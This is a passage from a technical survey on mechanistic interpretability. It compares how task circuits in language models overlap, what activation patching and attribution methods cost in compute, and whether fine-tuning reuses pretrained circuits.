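Here m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted prompts. When GPT-2 small has to name a capital's country, b is 6.12 and b′ is −6.72, so a circuit that scores 3 has a faithfulness of 9.72/12.84, or 0.76. To get cross-task faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues scaled this result by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit.

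The comparison covered nine tasks. For most of them, the circuit was the smallest one that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. Cross-task faithfulness correlated with the overlap in nodes (heads and MLP blocks) at 0.86 and with the overlap in edges at 0.83. A linear fit on node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve it.

These high correlations depend heavily on the easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common seldom work on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually do. For pairs in between, overlap predicts little. The circuit for naming a country from its capital had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for hypernymy (naming the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only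 0.2 on hypernymy. Two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar node overlap, 0.64, and high faithfulness in both directions.

The Jaccard index can't reflect such a difference because it is the same in both directions. The hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others, so it was likelier to contain what another task needed. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried a directional measure, the share of one task's circuit that the other circuit contains:

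coverage of B by A = |A ∩ B| / |B|

This showed that the hypernymy circuit covered many others, but it also made some pairs, including hypernymy and number comparison, look more similar than they were. Which components the circuits share matters as well as how many. One circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit and still had a faithfulness of zero on IOI.

### Nodes, edges and neurons

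Edge overlap is usually lower than node overlap, because two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. In GPT-2 small, every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Closely related tasks had overlaps of at least 0.6 for nodes and about 0.4 for edges. The hypernymy and capitals tasks had high node overlap but not high edge overlap.

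Even the low edge overlaps were well above chance. Two random sets of 300 edges, out of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, would have an index of about 0.005. But this comparison is a little unfair, because Hanna and colleagues built each circuit backwards from the output, adding only edges that led into the part already built. Random sets of connected edges would overlap more. Many tasks also need the same basic connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block.

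Edge overlap therefore separates tasks more sharply, but it doesn't correlate any better with cross-task faithfulness. The hypernymy circuit worked moderately well on the capitals task despite the lower edge overlap.

The choice between blocks and neurons can make an even larger difference. Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose two unrelated tasks each use a random 1% of the neurons in every block. Their lists of neurons would have an index of about 0.005, but their lists of blocks would have an index of 1, because both tasks use some neurons in every block. An analyst should therefore report which components a score refers to.

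### Circuits that overlap but don't transfer

Even with finer components, overlap may not predict transfer between circuits. Mondorf and colleagues found neuron-level circuits for ten string operations by training a mask that keeps as few activations as possible while preserving the model's output. Most pairs of circuits had an index of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

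These three circuits nevertheless did poorly on one another's tasks. The swap circuit got 27% of reversals right, and the reversal circuit got only 1% of swaps right. But the circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and the others largely contain it.

Mondorf and colleagues may have made transfer look worse by filling in the missing activations with averages from the circuit's original task, even when they tested the circuit on another task. The averages for a copying circuit come only from copying prompts, so they could push the model towards copying. An analyst can check this by repeating the test with averages from the new task or from a mixture of tasks.

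A circuit can also score well on a task it doesn't transfer to if that task's answers resemble those of the original task. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swap task across all output tokens, where 1 means the same output probabilities as the full model, but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two tasks' answers differ. Most symbols in a swapped string stay in place, so a circuit that only copies gets them right. Cross-task tests should therefore score the parts of the answer that differ between the tasks.

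### Weighted and signed scores

A Jaccard index gives a component that barely passed the threshold as much weight as one that does most of the work. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, and they encourage researchers to publish edge scores so that others can do this. They propose a weighted graph edit distance, which would measure how much one circuit has to change to become the other. A simpler option is a weighted form of the Jaccard index. If aᵢ and bᵢ are component i's effects on the two tasks, then:

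J_w = Σ min(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) / Σ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|)

The first step is to put the effects on a common scale by dividing each one by the total drop in logit difference that corrupting the prompt causes on its task. In GPT-2 small, that drop is 3.77 on IOI and 12.84 on the capitals task, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference accounts for 27% of the drop on IOI but only 8% on capitals.

Suppose four heads have these effects, as percentages of the total drop on each task:

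| Head | Effect on task A | Effect on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |

Two of the four heads affect both tasks, so the ordinary index is 0.50. The weighted index is (40 + 5)/(50 + 20 + 5 + 5) = 0.56. If a lower threshold added three more heads, each with an effect of 1% on only one task, the ordinary index would fall to 2/7 = 0.29, but the weighted index would fall only to 45/83 = 0.54. Weighting therefore makes the score much less sensitive to the threshold.

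The weighted index still treats head 2 as shared, although it helps on task A and hurts on task B. The analyst can show this by splitting the numerator into heads whose effects agree in sign and heads whose effects conflict. The heads that agree contribute 40/80 = 0.50 to the index, and those that conflict contribute 5/80 = 0.06. The inhibition heads in Merullo and colleagues' comparison are a real example of conflict, since they help on IOI and slightly hurt on the colour task.

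Reporting the two parts separately is better than combining them. A cosine of the signed effects, for example, lets agreement and conflict cancel. In the six-unit example at the start, the patching effects have a cosine of exactly 0, because the unit that helps on both tasks offsets the one that helps on task A and hurts on task B. Two tasks that shared no units would also have a cosine of 0.

Weighted scores need their own chance level and ceiling. The analyst can estimate the chance level by shuffling the effects among components of the same type and layer, and the ceiling by comparing two halves of one task's prompts. Weighting also lets one very important component dominate the result. Without head 1, the agreeing part of the score above would fall from 0.50 to zero. If the dominant component were one that nearly every task needs, such as the first MLP block, even unrelated tasks would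 get a high score. The analyst can detect this problem by recomputing the score without the component that has the largest effect, and by comparing both tasks with an unrelated third one.

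## What each measurement costs

Measuring activation overlap takes one forward pass per prompt, which means running the model once from input to output. Causal tests take more compute because they either rerun the model with components changed or compute gradients in a backward pass. Nanda assumes that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The totals below use that figure and are in forward passes. The figure is somewhat high for attribution methods, because about half the compute of a backward pass in training goes into gradients for the weights, which these methods don't need.

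### Passes for one task

Exact ablation or patching takes about n × k forward passes for n prompts and k components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) lists this as a drawback of activation patching. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so testing all 156 components on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 156,000 passes. The unpatched clean and corrupted runs add 2,000 more.

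Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many components the model has. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, that equals 4 forward passes. EAP-IG with five steps takes two forward passes to record the activations, then a forward and a backward pass for each of five blended prompts, which equals 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 forward passes. The ratio of 17 to 4 roughly matches Hanna and colleagues' statement that EAP-IG with five steps is five times slower than plain EAP.

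For 1,000 prompt pairs, the totals in forward passes are:

| Method | 156 heads and blocks | 32,491 edges | 300,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 1,000 | Not applicable | 1,000 |
| Exact ablation or patching | 156,000 | 32.5 million | 300 million |
| Attribution patching | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 17,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |

The first two columns are for GPT-2 small, and the last is for a model about the size of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. One pass through GPT-2 XL takes about 13 times as much compute as one through GPT-2 small, because it has about 13 times as many weights. Recording activations takes 2,000 passes rather than 1,000 if the analyst also runs a control prompt for each task prompt.

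Scoring a component separately at each token multiplies the number of passes in exact patching by the length of the prompt, but adds no passes to attribution patching. In GPT-2 XL, testing 1,200 heads at 100 positions takes 120,000 passes for a single pair, which is 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues give a more extreme example, a 70-billion-parameter model with 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in one 1,024-token prompt.

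More accurate gradient methods take more compute. Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for cancelling effects that repeats the backward pass once per layer. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, this adds the equivalent of 24 forward passes per pair in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-2 XL, though they describe a way to roughly halve this. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs handles one layer at a time. With five steps and 12 layers, it needs 60 forward and 60 backward passes per pair, equivalent to 180 forward passes.

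Some studies also calculate integrated gradients separately for each head. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that doing this with ten steps takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt, compared with five for EAP-IG. The compute needed for integrated gradients therefore depends on whether each backward pass scores every component or only one.

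Using attribution patching to choose which components to patch makes exact tests practical in large models. Suppose an analyst screens 300,000 neurons on 1,000 pairs, keeps the top 1,000 neurons and patches each of them on 100 pairs. The screening takes 4,000 passes and the patching takes 100,000, for a total of 104,000. Patching every neuron on all 1,000 pairs would take 300 million.

An analyst who wants to test every pair of components for redundancy cannot reduce the computation in this way. The 156 heads and blocks of GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs, and 300,000 neurons form 45 billion. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) projects that testing every pair within circuits already selected from ordinary models would finish within a day in only 15 of the 32 cases. Removing the main components as a group and scoring the rest again, as suggested earlier, finds many backups with about twice the original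 computation.

### Reported run times

Published timings show the same gap between exact tests and gradient estimates. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC, an automated search that tests edges one at a time, took about five hours on an A100 GPU to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large. EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradient estimates, each took less than ten seconds.

Learned masks fall between these extremes on small datasets. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train such a mask over a model's edges. They timed it against two other methods on the indirect object task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU:

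| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning takes about the same time in every column because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. These timings imply that EAP is faster below about 25,000 examples, which is far more than most overlap studies use. On a small dataset, Edge Pruning's advantage is that its circuits reproduce the model's output much more closely. In the last column, both methods process nearly the same number of examples but EAP takes four times as long, so counting passes does not reliably predict running time.

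A learned mask also depends on its random starting point, so measuring the ceiling for an overlap score takes extra training runs. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning from 12 starting points, circuits for the same task had Jaccard indices of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. At 45 minutes a run, 12 runs take nine hours per task. With attribution scores, the analyst can save one score per prompt and average each half of the prompts separately, which gives a split-half ceiling with no extra passes.

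Learned masks take a great deal of compute in large models. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours to find one circuit in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. They needed two circuits, one for prompts with an instruction and one for prompts with worked examples, so the comparison took about 2,240 GPU-hours. The two circuits shared 653 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.35.

### Costs that pass counts leave out

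Memory can rule out a method that would otherwise be fast enough. An analyst recording activations can keep only a running average for each component, but a backward pass needs the model's intermediate results to stay in memory until it has used them. In the 70-billion-parameter example above, one set of neuron activations for one prompt takes 5.4 GB at two bytes per number. Attribution patching uses three such sets (clean activations, corrupted activations and gradients), or about 16 GB, in addition to the model. Processing one layer or a few token positions at a time reduces the memory needed.

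Edge Pruning needs even more memory because it keeps the outputs of all earlier components separate instead of adding them together in the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues could not fit another learned-mask method on an 80 GB GPU for their larger models, even with one prompt at a time. They also left out any method that took more than a week to run.

Building matched prompts takes human time, and for a small model this may be the largest part of the work. Mueller and colleagues produced each set of IOI prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They used a chatbot to generate many of these, checked its suggestions by hand and confirmed that each name was a single token in all their models. Their science questions had no common template, so they changed only the order and labels of the answer options. This is much less work, but it favours components that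 track the options, as noted earlier. Activation overlap can be measured without matched pairs, but a well-controlled contrast needs them.

Using sparse-autoencoder features takes a lot of extra computation if nobody has released autoencoders for the model. Before scoring any task, the analyst must run the model on a large body of text and train an autoencoder for each layer of interest. Mueller and colleagues used public autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and reported no autoencoder results for Qwen-2.5.

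The analyst also has to validate the selected components. For each prompt pair, *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, runs the circuit, the full model, and the full model on the corrupted prompt. An analyst who tests several circuit sizes has to repeat only the circuit run. Hanna and colleagues tried 17 sizes in GPT-2 small. For 1,000 pairs, that takes 17,000 circuit runs and 2,000 full-model runs, slightly more than the 17,000 passes EAP-IG needs to score the edges. In larger models, checking faithfulness was their slowest step, and they cut it to 100 examples per task.

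Validation can also show that a method that uses less compute isn't good enough. In early tests for *Failure by Interference*, approximations such as EAP did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers used exact patching.

### The cost of a trial fine-tune

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model briefly on one task and test how the other changes. Each training example takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use as much compute as three forward passes. Training on 1,000 examples three times therefore takes the equivalent of 9,000 forward passes. Testing the second task on 1,000 prompts before and after training adds 2,000, for a total of 11,000.

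If the training examples are about as long as the prompts, this is close to the 8,000 passes that attribution patching takes for two tasks, and about a third of the 34,000 that EAP-IG takes. Exact patching of GPT-2 small's heads and blocks would take as much compute as 28 trial fine-tunes. Testing those components on only 50 pairs per task would still take about 15,800 passes, more than one trial fine-tune requires.

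The trial's results vary with the random seed, and three runs would raise the total to 31,000. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so a GPU that can handle attribution patching may not have enough memory to fine-tune the same model. Training a small set of added weights avoids most of this extra memory use, but it may not affect the second task in the same way as full fine-tuning.

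### More than two tasks

The compute needed for activation and attribution scores grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T, because the analyst scores each task once. Comparing the finished lists takes no further passes through the model. The compute for cross-task ablation grows with T², because the analyst removes each task's list in turn and tests the model on every task. The compute for cross-task faithfulness also grows with T², because each combination of circuit and task needs its own run.

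Trial fine-tuning combines both patterns. It takes only T training runs, but testing every fine-tuned model on every task takes T² evaluations. With 1,000 prompts per task, and training runs like the one above, the totals in forward passes are:

| Method | Growth | 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | T | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Attribution patching | T | 8,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
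| EAP-IG, five steps | T | 34,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| Cross-task ablation of finished lists | T² | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Trial fine-tunes, tested on every task | T and T² | 24,000 | 200,000 | 11 million |

With ten tasks, EAP-IG followed by cross-task ablation takes 270,000 passes, more than fine-tuning on all ten and testing the results. With 100 tasks, attribution patching alone takes less than a twenty-fifth of the compute of the trial fine-tunes. Using fewer prompts for each combination of tasks reduces the compute needed for both cross-task ablation and fine-tuning. At 100 prompts per combination, the part that grows with the square of the number of tasks (T²) falls from 10 million passes to 1 million.

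Measuring overlap between just two tasks is rarely worthwhile if training data is available and the model is small enough to fine-tune. A trial fine-tuning run directly measures the gain or loss that overlap is supposed to predict, and it doesn't need matched prompts. Measuring overlap is more useful when there are dozens of candidate tasks and the analyst can use scores that take little compute to decide which pairs to fine-tune. It is also more useful when the training data doesn't exist yet, or when the planned training is so long that a short trial would be a poor guide to its results.

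Validating every pair of tasks can take as much compute as the fine-tuning it was meant to avoid, so it makes sense to validate only the pairs that would affect a decision. A trial fine-tune shows only how performance changed, so finding out whether the new task relied on existing components requires measuring the model again after training.

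## Checking whether fine-tuning reused the components

Before testing a forecast of reuse, the analyst has to decide what would count as reuse. Researchers use the word for at least four outcomes, and each needs its own measurement.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same components matter before and after training | Find the task's circuit afresh in each model and compare the lists | Noisy lists look like change |
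| The pretrained circuit still works in the fine-tuned model | Ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness there | A very large circuit passes easily |
| The model learns the new task faster or from less data | Count the steps or examples needed to reach a set score, and compare with a control model | General ability and familiar formats also speed up learning |
| The old task improves or decays | Test the old task before and after training | The score can collapse while the components still work |

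None of these measurements directly shows that the new task relies on the old task's components. To test that, the analyst can find the old task's circuit in the pretrained model, fine-tune on the new task, then ablate the old circuit in the fine-tuned model and measure how much performance on the new task drops. Ablating random components from the same layers provides a control. Most of the studies below instead follow one task's circuit through training, which is easier.

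### Running the pretrained circuit in the fine-tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. Llama-7B got 66% right. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, both got 82%, although their fine-tuning data didn't involve boxes.

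Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, counting a head separately at each token position. They then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model by mean-ablating all the other heads and leaving the MLP blocks intact. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
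|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, training only a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. The pretrained circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models it does better than the full Llama-7B did.

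A fresh search in Goat found 175 heads, 54 of which were also in Llama's circuit, for a Jaccard index of 54/193 = 0.28. Random lists of these sizes would share about four heads. Because the circuits differ in size, the index could not have exceeded 72/175 = 0.41. Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as roughly a superset of Llama's, and it contains 75% of Llama's heads. The overlap score of 0.28 is much lower than the faithfulness score of 0.89 for the same fine-tuning run.

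They concluded that fine-tuning had added components to the circuit. But they began with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat before pruning the unhelpful ones, so some of the growth comes from this difference in starting size. They also ran Goat's circuit in the original Llama-7B, where it got 77% right, 11 points more than the full Llama-7B. They suggest that leaving out heads that hurt performance may explain part of this. Even so, many of the "added" heads could probably help before fine-tuning.

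The experiment doesn't show that arithmetic uses the box-tracking heads. Box tracking improved after fine-tuning and still used the same circuit, but nobody ablated that circuit to test its effect on arithmetic.

### Patching between the two models

Faithfulness shows whether the old circuit still works, but not which part of it improved. To find out, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between models instead of between prompts:

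1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the activation of one component or group.
2. Run the pretrained model on the same prompt, but overwrite the matching activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how much of the difference in performance disappears.

If P is the score, the result is:

share of gap closed = (P_patched − P_pretrained) / (P_fine-tuned − P_pretrained)

For example, a patch that raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 66% to 78% would close 12 of the 16 percentage points between it and Goat, or 75% of the gap. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name closed the whole gap, and patching the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy well above Llama's normal level.

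The patches worked, which is evidence that the two models encode this information in similar ways. A failed patch would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning could keep a component's role but change the format of its output.

A successful patch also doesn't show that training changed the patched heads. The heads that fetch the name come late in the circuit, so their activations reflect any improvement made in earlier layers. Copying a head's weights instead of its activations distinguishes changes in the head from changes in earlier layers, because the copied head then takes its inputs from the receiving model.

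In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tried both kinds of copying on models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, replacing the activations of just eight heads with their activations from a run without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the switched answers. They also replaced the relevant heads' query weights, which help set what a head attends to, and output weights, which help set what it writes, with the base model's. This barely changed the behaviour. Copying a fine-tuned model's early layers into its base model did change the behaviour, so the method can detect differences. Training had therefore mostly changed something other than those query and output weights, such as the information reaching the heads.

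They then compared checkpoints from just before and just after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers to problems. This stage made the hints more influential. Swapping the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers moved each checkpoint 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of hint influence.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues also patched random sets of six layers. In one of the two models, some of these sets moved 63 to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did. All of those sets included the layer with the main head that writes the answer. When Gupta and colleagues excluded that layer, 20 new random sets in each model all moved less than 30% of the difference. A cross-model patch can therefore look unspecific when the control includes a later step of the same mechanism.

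### Tasks the pretrained model can't yet do

Llama-7B could already track the contents of boxes fairly well before fine-tuning, which may have made its circuit more likely to survive. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and chose arithmetic tasks that the pretrained model performed poorly on. For example, fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy at continuing number sequences from 15.7% to as much as 94.6%.

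They used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each of several checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges, and then calculated a change rate:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number of nodes or edges that changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (number in the first circuit)

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on the three tasks the researchers highlight. The researchers also found that edges changed more than nodes when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, and in two larger models. They concluded that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

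Part of this difference comes from the counting method. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so if a head has ten edges and fine-tuning replaces nine of them, the head still counts as unchanged. The formula also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that leaves and later returns counts twice. The rate could therefore be much higher than the net change between the first circuit and the last.

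The pretrained circuits had faithfulness scores of at least 77% on the five main tasks, but the model they reproduced got most answers wrong. Comparing these circuits with the fine-tuned ones partly compares a failed method with a successful one, so low overlap is less surprising than it would be on a task the model had mastered before fine-tuning.

*Navigating by Old Maps* measures how much circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B change during fine-tuning by summing the absolute change in every edge's effect. The circuits changed even when the model had answered every question in the sample correctly before fine-tuning. Attention components changed more than MLP components, about twice as much on a task that involves repeating earlier text. But attention rankings were also less repeatable on that task, with a correlation of 0.66 between two samples of prompts, compared with 0.85 for MLPs,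 so measurement noise may account for some of the difference.

The strongest components can be much more stable than the full set of edges. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer from the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact. They ablated all 336 heads one at a time in the starting model and in models from six of their nine training methods. Seven or eight of the top eight heads were the same every time; random lists would share 0.2 heads on average. None of the top eight heads for answering from the prompt were in the top eight for a task that required recalling the memorised fact. Ablating the heads for answering from the prompt lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the prompt task and by 0.35 on the recall task.

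Some of these matches are not evidence of reuse, because a model that learns nothing also keeps all its heads. One reinforcement-learning run kept all eight, but it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt only from 55.8% to 56.9%, excluding answers that followed neither source. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gives stronger evidence, because it kept seven of the eight heads while raising the same measure from 59% to 96% on a test resembling its training data.

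### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training method affects how much of a circuit survives. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, and then with reinforcement learning. They used a learned mask to select the important attention heads in each model.

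| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of the starting circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is the share of the model's 576 heads that each new circuit contains, which is the overlap expected from a random list of the same length. After supervised fine-tuning, the overlap was only slightly above this level. The circuits are so large that keeping half of the original heads is little more than chance would produce.

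Reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model rather than the original one, so the results suggest that further training brought the circuit back towards its original form, not that reinforcement learning alone would have preserved it. Learned masks can vary from run to run, so part of the 16-point difference could be noise. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the second model also kept more of its earlier abilities. This fits the overlap scores, but one pair of training runs can't establish a link.

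They also tested whether training changed the most important heads the most. For each head, they compared its necessity, meaning how much disrupting it lowered the probability of the answer, with the change in its mask value. The correlation was −0.125 after supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.12) and 0.022 after reinforcement learning, so necessity didn't predict which heads would gain importance.

A head's importance may still have predicted how much it changed, but the correlation could have missed this because it used signed changes. Suppose the important heads all change by 0.5, half of them up and half down, while the unimportant heads stay the same. The correlation would be zero even though training had altered only the important heads. Using absolute changes would avoid this problem.

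### When learning speed and old-task scores disagree with the circuit

Fast learning can suggest that a model already has the components it needs. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained misleading hints. In chat format, the model then followed such hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Using patching to restore eight heads, identified earlier in another fine-tuned Llama, reversed 54 to 73% of the answers that the hints had changed. The fast learning alone could have had other causes, such as the model learning to answer in chat format, but the patching result ties the new behaviour to particular heads.

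Another way to use learning speed is to train only the components in a pretrained circuit and freeze the rest. If the new task needs those components, training them should work better than training a random selection. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, training 800 components chosen from the pretrained Mistral-7B was no better on arithmetic than training 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP components. Training components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked better.

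Wang, Hu and colleagues found something similar when they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. Accuracy on one addition and subtraction task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five randomly chosen layers. In both studies, the useful information came from a model that had already learned the task. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to avoid this first run by predicting the fine-tuned circuit from the pretrained weights, and reports that its predictions matched the actual circuit better than those of the other methods it tested.

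Experiments on vision models provide some contrary evidence. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training only the heads and MLP blocks selected by attribution in the pretrained model. The most efficient rival method needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much training compute to reach the same accuracy. Pretrained circuits may therefore be a better guide for some tasks than for others.

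The old task's score can be the most misleading of the four measurements. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating strings that used the other rules. But when a dropped rule appeared in the prompt, they still interpreted it correctly, and their activations still represented it as equivalent to a retained rule. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps than the ability to produce the dropped rules.

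The same thing happened with a model trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, while its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered its French immediately if French text was reintroduced before that deterioration, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. An analyst can therefore test whether the components survived by briefly retraining the model on the old task. If its score recovers much faster than a model without that ability could learn the task, the components probably survived.

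The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving it should double the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruple the time until the representation does. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of the representation to random variation between training batches, which gradually moves the weights. Two fine-tuning runs could therefore reach the same old-task score but retain very different amounts of the old mechanism.

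### Reuse or replacement

As with comparisons between tasks, the same change can look like replacement when comparing neurons and like reuse when comparing layers. Herring and colleagues found this pattern after instruction tuning. In each base model and in its instruction-tuned version, they listed the 200 neurons whose activations differed most between two sets of prompts. Across three tasks and two model families, the paired lists shared only 8.5 to 29% of their neurons. On a task about capital cities, Llama-3.2-1B shared 29 of the 200 and Qwen2.5-3B shared 58. However, the distribution of the listed neurons across layers hardly changed. In the Llama model, 89% of the neurons for capitals were in the last three layers before instruction tuning and 86.5% afterwards.

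Herring and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons, but this is hard to judge without knowing how repeatable their lists of neurons are. For capitals and subject–verb agreement, each list came from only 16 prompts, so new prompts might have produced quite different lists from the same model. They also selected neurons by activation, so a neuron could drop off the list without becoming less important to the task.

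Whether a head counts as reused can depend on whether it has to keep its role. Llama's box-tracking circuit has 40 heads that fetch the object's name, and 13 of them are missing from the corresponding group in Goat. Five of those 13 are still in Goat's circuit, but in the group that passes on positions. The overlap of 54 excludes these five, but comparing the circuits without separating heads into groups would include them.

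A mechanism can also persist as a direction in the residual stream (a pattern across many units), even if different neurons produce it. Gupta and Gupta calculated the average difference in activations between answers that followed the prompt and answers that followed memory. The starting model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.915 to 0.984 with the directions from four trained versions. Subtracting the starting model's direction from the activations of a model trained on answer pairs reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Some of this drop came from an increase in answers that followed neither source, from 27% to 41%.

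At each level of detail, the analyst can tell replacement from noise by comparing the overlap between the two models with the overlap between two halves of the prompts within each model (the split-half overlap). If the neuron lists have an overlap index of 0.11 between models and a split-half index of 0.15, there is little evidence of replacement. If the split-half index is 0.60, most of the measured change is probably real. When the important layers stay the same but the important neurons change, reporting exactly that is clearer than choosing between "reuse" and "replacement". Someone who plans to freeze particular neurons during fine-tuning needs those neurons to keep their roles, while someone deciding which layers to monitor may not.

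## Why the two overlaps should predict different things

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For an MLP neuron, the size of a step depends partly on how active the neuron is and partly on how much its activation affects the loss. Activation overlap relates to the first factor and causal-importance overlap to the second, so they should predict different effects of fine-tuning.

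### The first training step for one neuron

At each token, a neuron multiplies the block's input x by its input weights u, passes the total z through an activation function g, and writes the result to the residual stream through its output weights v:

z = u · x

a = g(z)

contribution to the residual stream = a v

Let δ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the block's output. With a learning rate of η, the first step changes the two sets of weights by:

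Δv = −η a δ

Δu = −η (v · δ) g′(z) x

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, derived the version for transformers, which adds up these products over every token in the prompt.

The neuron's output weights v change in proportion to its activation a, even if v is zero. Its input weights change only if v · δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation, is not zero. Attribution patching uses the same kind of gradient.

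Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 but output weights of zero, so ablating it has no effect on any task. If η is 0.1 and δ is (−1, 0), the first training step leaves the input weights unchanged but changes the output weights to (0.2, 0), so the neuron now affects the model's output. If δ stays the same, v · δ is now −0.2, so the second step changes the input weights too. By contrast, a neuron that outputs max(0, z) with z below zero has an activation and a slope of zero, so neither set of weights changes.

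Activity therefore limits which neurons the first training step can change, while causal importance shows which neurons the model already uses. An important neuron may hardly change. For example, if the model already gives the right token a probability of 99%, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is only −0.01, so every neuron gets a weak training signal, however much the answer depends on it.

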